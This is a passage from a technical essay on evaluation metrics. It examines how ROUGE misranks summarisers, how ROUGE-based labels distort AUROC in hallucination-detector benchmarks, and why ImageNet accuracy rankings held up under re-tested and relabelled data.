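The human judgements and ROUGE scores in the table come from different articles. People judged articles published in 2022, because GPT-3 might have been trained on the older test articles. The ROUGE scores are from those older articles, which came with the reference summaries used to compute ROUGE. Goyal and colleagues noticed no difference in the quality of GPT-3's summaries between the two sets, and the change of articles seems unlikely to account for a 20-point gap. The judges also differed in taste, and all three chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles.

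BRIO's advantage on ROUGE came largely from having learned the style of the references. Results from T0 support this. T0 outscored GPT-3 on CNN, Daily Mail and XSum, which T0 had trained on, but GPT-3 had the higher ROUGE-L score on Newsroom, which T0 had not trained on, by 22.2 to 21.4. Familiarity with a particular set of references therefore raised ROUGE scores by several points, even when it made the summaries no more useful to readers.

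ROUGE's reliance on reference summaries would matter less if the references were good. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate the references alongside summaries from ten language models and two systems trained on the references. In the table, faithfulness is the share of ratings in which people judged a summary true to its article, and the other two scores run from 1 to 5. Instruct Davinci is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and Pegasus was trained on each dataset's references.

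| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Pegasus, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| Instruct Davinci, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSum references | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, XSum | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, XSum | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The references scored below most of the systems, even though ROUGE rates systems by how closely their summaries resemble those references. XSum's references are so unfaithful partly because the dataset uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and removes it from the article. Facts that appeared only in that sentence are then missing from the text to be summarised, so a model trained on these pairs learns to add details that aren't in the text. When Zhang and colleagues showed Instruct Davinci five XSum references as examples,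 its faithfulness score fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

The CNN/Daily Mail highlights had a different history but a similar problem. Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, against 6.23 for lead-3. Lead-3 was 50% longer, however, and at equal length its estimated score was 5.68, only slightly better than the highlights. The researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which raters had preferred lead-3 by at least three points. Thirteen of these highlights left out a key point, often because the journalist expected people to have read the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. Fabbri and colleagues found highlights that ended with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news.

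To get better references, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers $4 for each article they summarised. Raters compared these summaries with Instruct Davinci's and liked the two about equally. When the researchers recalculated ROUGE-L for XSum against the freelancers' summaries, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. ROUGE therefore failed on XSum largely because the references were poor. It would still fail on the bridge example, where the reference is good, but better references would have prevented some of the worst rankings.

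### The case for ROUGE

One argument for ROUGE is that it reflected the biggest improvement in summarisation during its first 15 years in use. In *SummEval*, most metrics and the experts gave their highest scores to the large pretrained models. ROUGE also took much less work than human evaluation. Fabbri and colleagues had to collect 12,800 sets of ratings to compare 16 systems on 100 articles, while a program can score a system on all 11,490 test articles without human raters.

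Large differences in ROUGE between systems are better evidence of quality than small ones. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which gaps of five or more ROUGE points generally agreed with human preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that, among language models not trained on CNN/Daily Mail, a lead of more than five ROUGE-L points on that dataset usually went with better human ratings. Across all the systems they tested, the tau between ROUGE-L and human ratings of relevance was 0.72, which means the two agreed on which system was better in 86% of pairs.

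That figure is three times the 0.24 in *SummEval*, and the choice of systems may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues included early GPT-3 models that ignored the instruction to summarise, and their systems' average relevance ranged from 1.84 to 4.60, compared with 3.15 to 4.27 in *SummEval*. As with BLEU, ranking systems with a metric is easier when some of them are very bad.

Researchers competing on CNN/Daily Mail mostly published gains of a point or less, far too small for ROUGE to measure dependably. Even a large gap could mislead when the systems worked differently. BRIO beat GPT-3 by about seven points on CNN articles, but people preferred GPT-3's summaries. In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended using BLEU to track changes to one system or to compare systems of the same kind, and their advice applies equally well to ROUGE.

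### Evaluating summaries in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report ROUGE in 2025 and 2026, often alongside newer methods that need no reference. One is to give an LLM judge the article and the summary and ask it to score qualities such as coherence and relevance. Another is to split the summary into short factual claims and have a model check each claim against the article:

factual score = claims that the article supports / all claims in the summary

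This catches the error in the bridge example, because the article doesn't support the claim that the council rejected the bridge. But the formula measures only precision. A summary that makes one true but trivial claim scores 100%, and so does lead-3, since every claim in it comes from the article. A developer who optimised only this score would again have a reason to copy.

Automatic checkers can also give accurate summaries low scores because their wording is new. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues tested several early checkers, which gave GPT-3 low factual scores on most of the datasets, although the researchers rarely found a mistake when they read its summaries. Such checkers tended to give lower scores to systems that paraphrased more. Some had been trained on the old datasets, using the references as examples of accurate summaries, so they favoured that style even though they scored summaries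 without a reference. LLM judges are more flexible, but they can favour longer summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did, and they remain open to metric interference.

Researchers still use human comparison as the standard for checking these methods, but it has become harder as summaries have improved. When Zhang and colleagues' raters chose between summaries by the freelancers and by Instruct Davinci, their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Each rater had a fairly stable preference, but the preferences differed. Zhang and colleagues suggested evaluating summaries in particular applications, where it is clearer what the reader needs. Kryściński and colleagues had already found in 2019 that people agreed more when given three questions that a summary had to answer. The number of sentences per article that at least three of the five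 people considered important rose from 0.63 to 1.39.

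## ROUGE as a test of truth in hallucination detection

By 2023, researchers were also using ROUGE to decide whether a language model's answer to a question was true. Language models sometimes produce fluent, confident falsehoods, which researchers call *hallucinations*. A hallucination detector scores how likely each answer is to be false. To evaluate a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false.

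Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many researchers labelled them automatically. They used questions with short reference answers, calculated the ROUGE-L F1 score of the model's answer against the reference, and called the answer false if the score was below a cut-off. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) lists four papers from 2024 that used this method, one with a cut-off of 0.3 and three with 0.5.

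With the labels in place, researchers usually grade the detector by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows what share of the false answers a detector catches, and what share of the correct ones it wrongly flags, as its alarm becomes more sensitive. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = probability that a random false answer scores higher than a random correct one

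A detector that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every false answer above every correct one gets 1. Researchers like AUROC because they don't have to choose a threshold for flagging answers, and because it isn't affected by the share of answers that are false. But its accuracy depends on the labels that mark each answer as correct or false.

### How a correct answer gets a false label

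*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813". The table compares the model's answer (third row) with three invented ones, using a cut-off of 0.3.

| Answer | Words | ROUGE-L | Label from ROUGE | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 1 | 1.00 | correct | correct |
| In 1815 | 2 | 0 | false | false |
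| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 12 | 0.15 | false | correct |
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and first published in London in 1815 | 15 | 0 | false | false |

The third answer contains the whole reference, but its 11 other words lower the score to 2 × 1/(12 + 1) = 0.15. With a one-word reference, an answer of n words can score at most 2/(n + 1), so every answer of six words or more is labelled "false", even if it is correct. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same happens to every answer of four words or more.

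Suppose a detector scores each answer only by its word count. Under the true labels, it ranks the false answer above the correct one in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Under the ROUGE labels, "1813" is the only answer marked correct and also the shortest, so the same detector gets an AUROC of 1.00. Any detector whose score rises with length benefits in the same way.

ROUGE can also count a wrong answer as correct. When a model said that a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had "23 episodes" and the reference was "24 episodes", the shared word gave the answer a score of 0.5, above the cut-off of 0.3. Janiak and colleagues report that the most common error is wrongly penalising long answers.

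ROUGE was designed to score summaries of a fixed length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, point out that such metrics also suited older question-answering systems, because those systems were trained to answer in the style of the references. A chatbot that answers in full sentences has not been trained to match that style.

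### The 2025 re-evaluation

Janiak and colleagues released their study in August 2025 and published it that November. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 11,600 questions from three datasets: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The prompt included either no examples or five, and asked for the briefest possible answer. They labelled each answer once by ROUGE-L, with a cut-off of 0.3, and once by an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared the answer with the reference. They counted refusals as false.

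To find out which labels to trust, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

Precision and recall here refer to finding the false answers. The figures fit a sample with 70 false answers. Both methods would then have caught 67 of them, but ROUGE would have flagged 100 correct answers as well, against 24 for the judge. On those counts, the agreement column is *Cohen's kappa*:

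kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

ROUGE would have matched people on 97 of the 200 answers, when chance alone would give about 80.

They then graded the detectors against both sets of labels. *Perplexity* measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. *Semantic entropy* groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Eigenscore measures how varied the model's internal representations are across several answers, and eRank measures how varied they are within one answer. The table gives each detector's AUROC when the prompt contained no examples.

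| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |

On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, the detector that scored best against ROUGE labels was a word count or something very similar. Semantic entropy ranked last of these five detectors under ROUGE labels and first under the judge's labels. Changing the labels therefore changed which method looked worth pursuing, as well as how good each one looked.

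Janiak and colleagues ran into this problem themselves when they adapted eRank as a new detector. It looked promising under ROUGE but did not reliably track false answers under the judge's labels. They present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop methods.

### How far the results hold

Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose many of the 200 answers from cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so that they could study ROUGE's failures. The judge's figures imply that it labeled about 55% of the sample correct, compared with 36% to 39% of all Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Selecting answers this way can make the weaker method look worse than it is on typical answers, so 0.142 shouldn't be read as ROUGE's usual agreement with people.

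In a fairer test, Valjakka and colleagues chose 300 questions at random from three datasets and had a person label three models' answers to each, 900 in all. Even at the cut-off that best fitted the human labels, ROUGE-L agreed with them at a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.48, depending on the model, whereas two people agreed with each other at 0.81. The best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the commonly used 0.3 and 0.5. ROUGE is therefore a poor source of labels on ordinary answers too, though not as poor as 0.142 suggests.

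The study's text also contradicts its table. The preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) says in its abstract that ROUGE has extremely low precision, but says in its results that ROUGE "exhibits high precision but fails to detect many hallucinations". The published version corrects that sentence but still refers to ROUGE's high precision in the next paragraph. The table supports the abstract because ROUGE missed very few false answers and raised many false alarms.

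The headline result is a drop in AUROC of "up to 45.9%", for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the 45.9% comes from dividing the difference by the lower figure. A drop is normally measured from the starting value, which gives about 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, not zero. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent value.

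The 0.852 is odd because, in the same paper, Mistral's perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer (a correlation of −0.42). Labels that treat long answers as false should therefore have lowered perplexity's AUROC, probably below 0.5. None of the published AUROC values is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers may have reversed the scores of any detector that did worse than chance. If so, perplexity scored well because the answers labelled false tended to be the ones the model found most probable.

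Some detectors improved under the judge's labels, although the paper concludes that performance dropped steeply "across all methods". On Llama's TriviaQA answers, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. Averaged over the three datasets, both also did slightly better on Llama. The large drops were mostly on Mistral's answers.

Mistral's style of answering probably explains much of the difference. Without examples, ROUGE labelled only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct. With five short examples in the prompt, ROUGE's figure rose to 20.9% and the judge's fell slightly, to 35.8%. The examples made the answers look more like the references without making them more accurate. Prompting with examples is also the best case for ROUGE labels, which take little compute and are exactly repeatable. With the examples in Llama's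 prompt, 87% of the answers that ROUGE labelled incorrect were also incorrect according to the judge.

### Length as a signal and as a confounder

A detector that responds to length may be picking up a real signal, because false answers tend to be longer. When Janiak and colleagues asked a model the same questions in three ways, its accuracy was 69.7% for brief answers, 63.4% for ordinary ones and 60.4% for detailed ones. An answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that the share of hallucinated responses in one dataset rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

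Janiak and colleagues therefore tested length as a detector under the judge's labels. These are the average AUROCs over the three datasets, with five examples in the prompt:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among the ten | 0.751 | 0.610 |
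| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, average length beat every other method except semantic entropy. That is a strong result for a method that ignores the content of the answers, and a new detector ought to beat it. But the paper's claim that length often matches or exceeds more sophisticated methods needs qualifying, because no length measure beat semantic entropy on average for either model, with or without examples.

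Santilli and colleagues found length even weaker. They tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets, and length did well when ROUGE labeled the answers but came last when LLM judges did. The two studies used different models, judges and competing detectors, which may account for the disagreement. In chest X-ray reading, however, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.843 for length alone and 0.858 for a model that also used confidence and question type. How well length detects hallucinations depends on the task and the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked for detailed answers, the correct and false ones had almost the same average length.

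ROUGE labels exaggerate any real signal in the detectors' scores. Answer length is a *confounder* because it affects both the labels and the scores, which makes them agree for the wrong reason. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, adding length but no information. With four repetitions, AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open.

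Random mistakes in the labels would do less harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show what happens if each label is flipped with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 score about 0.74 and 0.66, so the better one still ranks higher. Santilli and colleagues proved that this ranking is no longer guaranteed when the labelling errors are correlated with the detector's score.

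One simple fix is to use ROUGE-L recall, which ignores the extra words and gives the *Pride and Prejudice* answer full marks. Santilli and colleagues compared metrics with human labels for 450 answers and found that recall with a cut-off of 1 did better than the F1 versions but worse than LLM judges. However, a model can gain credit under recall by listing several possible answers.

### Labels in 2026

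Papers still differ in how they decide whether an answer is correct. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) uses ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, alongside a second set of labels based on embeddings. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (October 2026) accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.7 or if its score on BLEURT, the learned metric from translation, is above 0.5. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer. This removes the penalty for long answers, but a short reference can match part of an unrelated word.

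Other researchers have switched to LLM judges. *CHORD* (2026) cites the re-evaluations of ROUGE as its reason. *HALP* (2026) also checked its judge against people, who agreed with it on 97% of 200 examples. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) addresses length by reporting AUROC separately for short and long outputs.

Like ROUGE, a judge model can wrongly penalize a correct answer that adds detail to the reference. Valjakka and colleagues gave several judges two definitions of a hallucination. The first covered any claim that the reference didn't support, and the second covered only claims that contradicted the reference or were factually false. Under the first definition, "Paris, the capital of France" is a hallucination if the reference is just "Paris". On Mistral's answers, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels was 0.021 with the first definition and 0.619 with the second. Claude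 Opus 4.7 scored 0.693 and 0.706, so it apparently didn't count correct extra details as hallucinations even under the first definition. A stronger judge model therefore doesn't guarantee good labels.

The choice of labels also leaves researchers room to favour their own method. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the labelling rule that most favoured each of 14 detectors. With these rules, 13 of the detectors reached the top three more often than under an average of several judges. Answer length, used as a detector, reached the top three in 56% of the tests, up from 31%. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend grading detectors against several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation in a detector's score.

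A test can have faults that better labels don't fix. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that four of six popular datasets put the answer text into the prompt, so detectors could exploit differences in wording. On RAGTruth, where models wrote freely and experts labelled the results, all 22 detectors they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

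## Classification accuracy on ImageNet

Researchers have competed since 2010 on ImageNet, the best-known test of image classifiers. Classifiers are scored against its labels, thousands of which are wrong. But the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same when researchers rebuilt the test set, corrected its labels or swapped in quite different pictures.

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs filed under nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database. The name usually refers to the part used in an annual contest, which followed the common task method. According to ImageNet (2012), every team received 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The organisers collected another 150,000 photographs from Flickr and other sites. They released labels for 50,000 of these, called the validation set, and used the rest to judge the entries. Most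 later papers report results on the validation set, so in practice it became the test set.

### One guess or five

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images for which a system's first guess matches the label. *Top-5 accuracy* is the share for which any of its first five guesses matches. The ImageNet contest ranked teams by top-5 error, which is 100% minus top-5 accuracy.

The organisers allowed five guesses because each image had only one label and many images showed several objects. They had searched the web for each category and asked people whether each result showed that category. A photograph found by searching for "desk" therefore got the label "desk", even if it also showed a monitor and a keyboard. With one guess, a system that answered "monitor" would be marked wrong.

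Allowing five guesses only partly solves this problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog sitting on a street. A system that guesses two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no credit if the label is another breed, although all five guesses are plausible. A system that makes four absurd guesses gets full credit if its fifth matches the label.

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep neural network, in the ImageNet competition and had a top-5 error of about 15%. The next best team had about 26%. AlexNet's lead over the University of Oxford's entry was between 10.8 and 11.7 percentage points for any number of guesses from one to five, so the choice of five didn't decide the result. Computer vision researchers soon switched to deep networks, and top-5 error fell to 7% in 2014 and 4% by 2018.

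### Rebuilding the test set

By then, researchers had been comparing systems on the same 50,000 images for years, often adjusting their designs after seeing the scores. Some of the progress might have come from fitting those particular images, in which case it would disappear on new ones.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested existing models on a new test set built in the same way as the original. The researchers searched Flickr for photographs from the same period and, like the original team, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given category. The grids included some original images, so the researchers could choose new ones that workers selected about as often. The new test set had 10,000 images, ten per category.

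| Model | Original top-1 accuracy | New top-1 accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (pre-2012 method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) tested existing models on a new set of images, collected by closely following the original dataset's procedure. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet.

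Recht and colleagues divided the possible causes into three: chance, fitting to the old images, and a difference between the two sets of images. Chance could account for only about one point with 10,000 images. To separate the other two, they compared models from different years. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so fitting should have made them lose more. They lost slightly less:

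new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A ten-point gain in accuracy on the old images came with an 11-point gain on the new ones. This is strong evidence against simple overfitting, in which scores rise on the old images but models don't actually improve. It doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score on new images by the same amount. Ruling that out would require images that the original team had set aside at random and kept secret.

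The choice of images had a large effect. When the researchers used the ten images per category that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set, instead of 12 points lower. That 14-point difference is as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest deep networks developed after AlexNet. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), later research traced the drop to a statistical bias that the replication had accidentally introduced.

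A simple model shows how accuracy can fall this far without changing the order. Suppose that each system has a skill s, and that the difficulty of images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every system. A fall of 0.34 predicts new accuracies of 72.9% for PNASNet, 67.1% for ResNet-152, 43.0% for AlexNet and 23.5% for Fisher vectors, all within about a point of the real figures. Recht and colleagues offered the model as an illustration and didn't claim that it was the true explanation.

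Other evidence suggests that reusing a test set does less damage than statisticians feared. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where the final ranking used data that contestants had never been scored on, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. ImageNet's many categories may have further limited overfitting. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, studied how far someone could inflate a score by submitting k classifiers and seeing only their accuracy on n images. With two categories, the worst case is roughly √(k/n). With m categories, it is at most the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. For 500 submissions on 50,000 images, these formulas give about 10 percentage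 points with two categories and 1 point with a thousand.

### Correcting the labels

Testing on new images labelled by the same method can't reveal whether systems have learned the quirks of the labels. Beyer and colleagues therefore relabelled the original images. They collected candidate labels from six image models and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 images, five people judged up to eight candidates at once. The original annotators had considered one category at a time, so they could accept a school bus as a "passenger car". The new procedure produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no remaining labels.

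A system's *ReaL accuracy* (from "reassessed labels") is the share of images for which its first guess matches any of the new labels.

| Guesses from | Accuracy on original labels | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.56 | 79.01 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24 | 84.79 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |
| The original labels themselves | 100 | 90.02 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels was associated with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels but by almost nothing on ReaL.

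This slowdown is partly a ceiling effect, because the best models had fewer errors left to correct. Measuring the percentage of errors removed accounts for this. Between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, errors fell by 23% on the original labels and 28% on the new ones. Between ResNet-152 and Noisy Student, they fell by 47% and 38%. Recent progress was therefore smaller than it looked on the original labels, though the slopes exaggerate the difference.

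The category "desktop computer" shows where the extra points came from. Most pictures in this category also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time because it had learned which of the objects the label was likely to name. The much older VGG-16 did this too, matching the original label 60.0% of the time, but the newest models did it more often and in more categories.

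Even so, among the 29 individual models that Beyer and colleagues list, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places in the ranking under the new labels. A researcher who picked the model with the higher original score would therefore nearly always have picked the one with the higher ReaL accuracy.

### Transfer to other pictures

Few people need to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. Researchers more often take a network trained on ImageNet and reuse it for another task, such as recognising plants or scoring the output of image generators. Ranking networks by ImageNet accuracy is more useful if it also predicts which network will do best on these tasks.

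Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, cars and flowers. When they kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99. The correlation was 0.96 when they continued training the whole network on the new pictures (*fine-tuning*). When they trained the networks from scratch on the new pictures, it dropped to 0.55, mainly because of the seven smallest datasets.

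The 0.99 correlation also depended on training all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. For networks released by their developers, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used techniques such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of each label. These techniques changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but on the other datasets they lowered the fixed networks' accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16. Keeping every setting that raised the ImageNet score could therefore have made a network worse for this kind of reuse.

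In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have arrived at the same network designs if they had competed on a different dataset. Their dataset has as many categories as ImageNet, but none in common with it. A program selected the pictures from a huge web crawl by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the results, so many labels are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs from scratch, and they limited the tuning in advance so that they would not keep adjusting a design until it reached its expected rank.

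The best design reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. This is impressive for such different data, although the nine were chosen as influential milestones, which usually have larger gaps between them than rival papers from a single year.

Other datasets give less reassuring results. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 randomly chosen CNN designs, also trained from scratch. The designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but did badly on one called Powerline.

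Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets that experts collected for practical purposes. The slopes below are for networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. A slope of 0.11 means networks that scored ten points higher on ImageNet tended to score about one point higher on the task.

| Task | Slope | Correlation |
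|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf diseases | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A flat line could mean that a task has no room for improvement. That is probably true of the satellite images, where most networks exceeded 99% accuracy. The eye disease task did have room. Fang and colleagues improved their results with larger images, more varied training pictures and extra data, and the old ResNet-50 then did slightly better than the larger ResNet-152. The melanoma result depended partly on the metric, since plain accuracy followed the ImageNet order more closely than AUROC, which the slope in the table uses.

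The researchers suspect that the source of the pictures matters. All 12 datasets in the earlier transfer study came from the web, as ImageNet did, while hospital scans and camera-trap pictures did not. Comparisons on ImageNot can't test this, because its pictures also came from the web. For four of the six tasks, a network's average result on the other five predicted its rank better than ImageNet accuracy did. The practical tasks therefore seem to share some requirement that ImageNet doesn't measure. A model that assigns each system a single skill can't represent that requirement.

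### Why accuracy held up better than ROUGE

Classification accuracy is probably harder to inflate than summary scores based on word overlap, partly because a label is either right or wrong. A false summary can score well by sharing words with the reference, and adding stray words can raise its score further. An image classifier can't benefit from padding because its number of guesses is fixed, so it usually has to recognise more pictures to score higher.

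If that is the reason, accuracy should become unreliable on images with several valid labels or an incorrect original label. The desktop computer example fits this prediction, and so does a larger relabelling in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Trained annotators judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found more than one valid label for a third of the images.

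They also compared networks trained on ImageNet's labels, such as EVA-02, with general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4. EVA-02 scored 91.3% on the original labels, while GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%. But on 2,763 images whose single correct label differed from the original, GPT-5.4 was right 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%. The published figures imply that EVA-02 repeated the original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images where the annotators had replaced it. It may have been right about some of these, since the annotators were not experts on animal species. Still, EVA-02 had apparently learned many of the original labellers' mistakes, much as BRIO learned the style of its reference summaries.

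ImageNot preserved the ranking despite very noisy labels, so clean labels can't be the whole explanation. As with hallucination detectors, random label errors lower the scores but tend to preserve the ranking. The ranking can change when some systems have learned the errors and others haven't. In Volkov and colleagues' comparison of ten models, correcting the labels moved EfficientNetV2 from third place to fifth and SigLIP2, which learned from captioned web images, from sixth to fourth. For most of ImageNet's history, competing systems had trained on the same images and labels, so they had similar chances to learn the same errors.

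The comparison with text metrics also makes ImageNet look somewhat better than it should, because researchers checked BLEU and ROUGE against people's opinions of the output but mostly checked ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on other images. The practical tasks come closest to testing usefulness, and ImageNet accuracy predicted results on those tasks poorly.

### Rankings and scores in 2025 and 2026

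Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues. In the essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including Goodhart's law. But he argues from ImageNet's history that the main scientific contribution of benchmarks is the ranking of models, which often carries over to new data even when the scores do not.

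A statistical framework called generalizability theory expresses the difference in two formulas:

reliability of rankings = V_models / (V_models + V_individual)

reliability of scores = V_models / (V_models + V_individual + V_shared)

V_models is the variance between models. V_individual is the variance from changes in conditions that affect models differently, and V_shared is the variance from changes that raise or lower all scores together. If V_models is 64, V_individual is 1 and V_shared is 36, the reliability is 0.98 for the rankings but only 0.63 for the scores. Recht and colleagues' new test set caused a shared change.

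Hardt doesn't expect rankings of language models to be as stable. Developers train these models on different data, often undisclosed, and a weaker model may win because its training data included more material like the test. *Position* (2025) likewise limits the claim about stable rankings to models trained on the same data. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same examples before testing it. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, because adding a weak model can change the order of the best ones.

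*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined nine benchmarks for AI agents and found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all of them. On several, adding tasks made the rankings more reliable, but the scores' reliability stayed near zero. A developer could use such a benchmark to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether either one meets a fixed standard.

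## Fréchet Inception Distance in image generation

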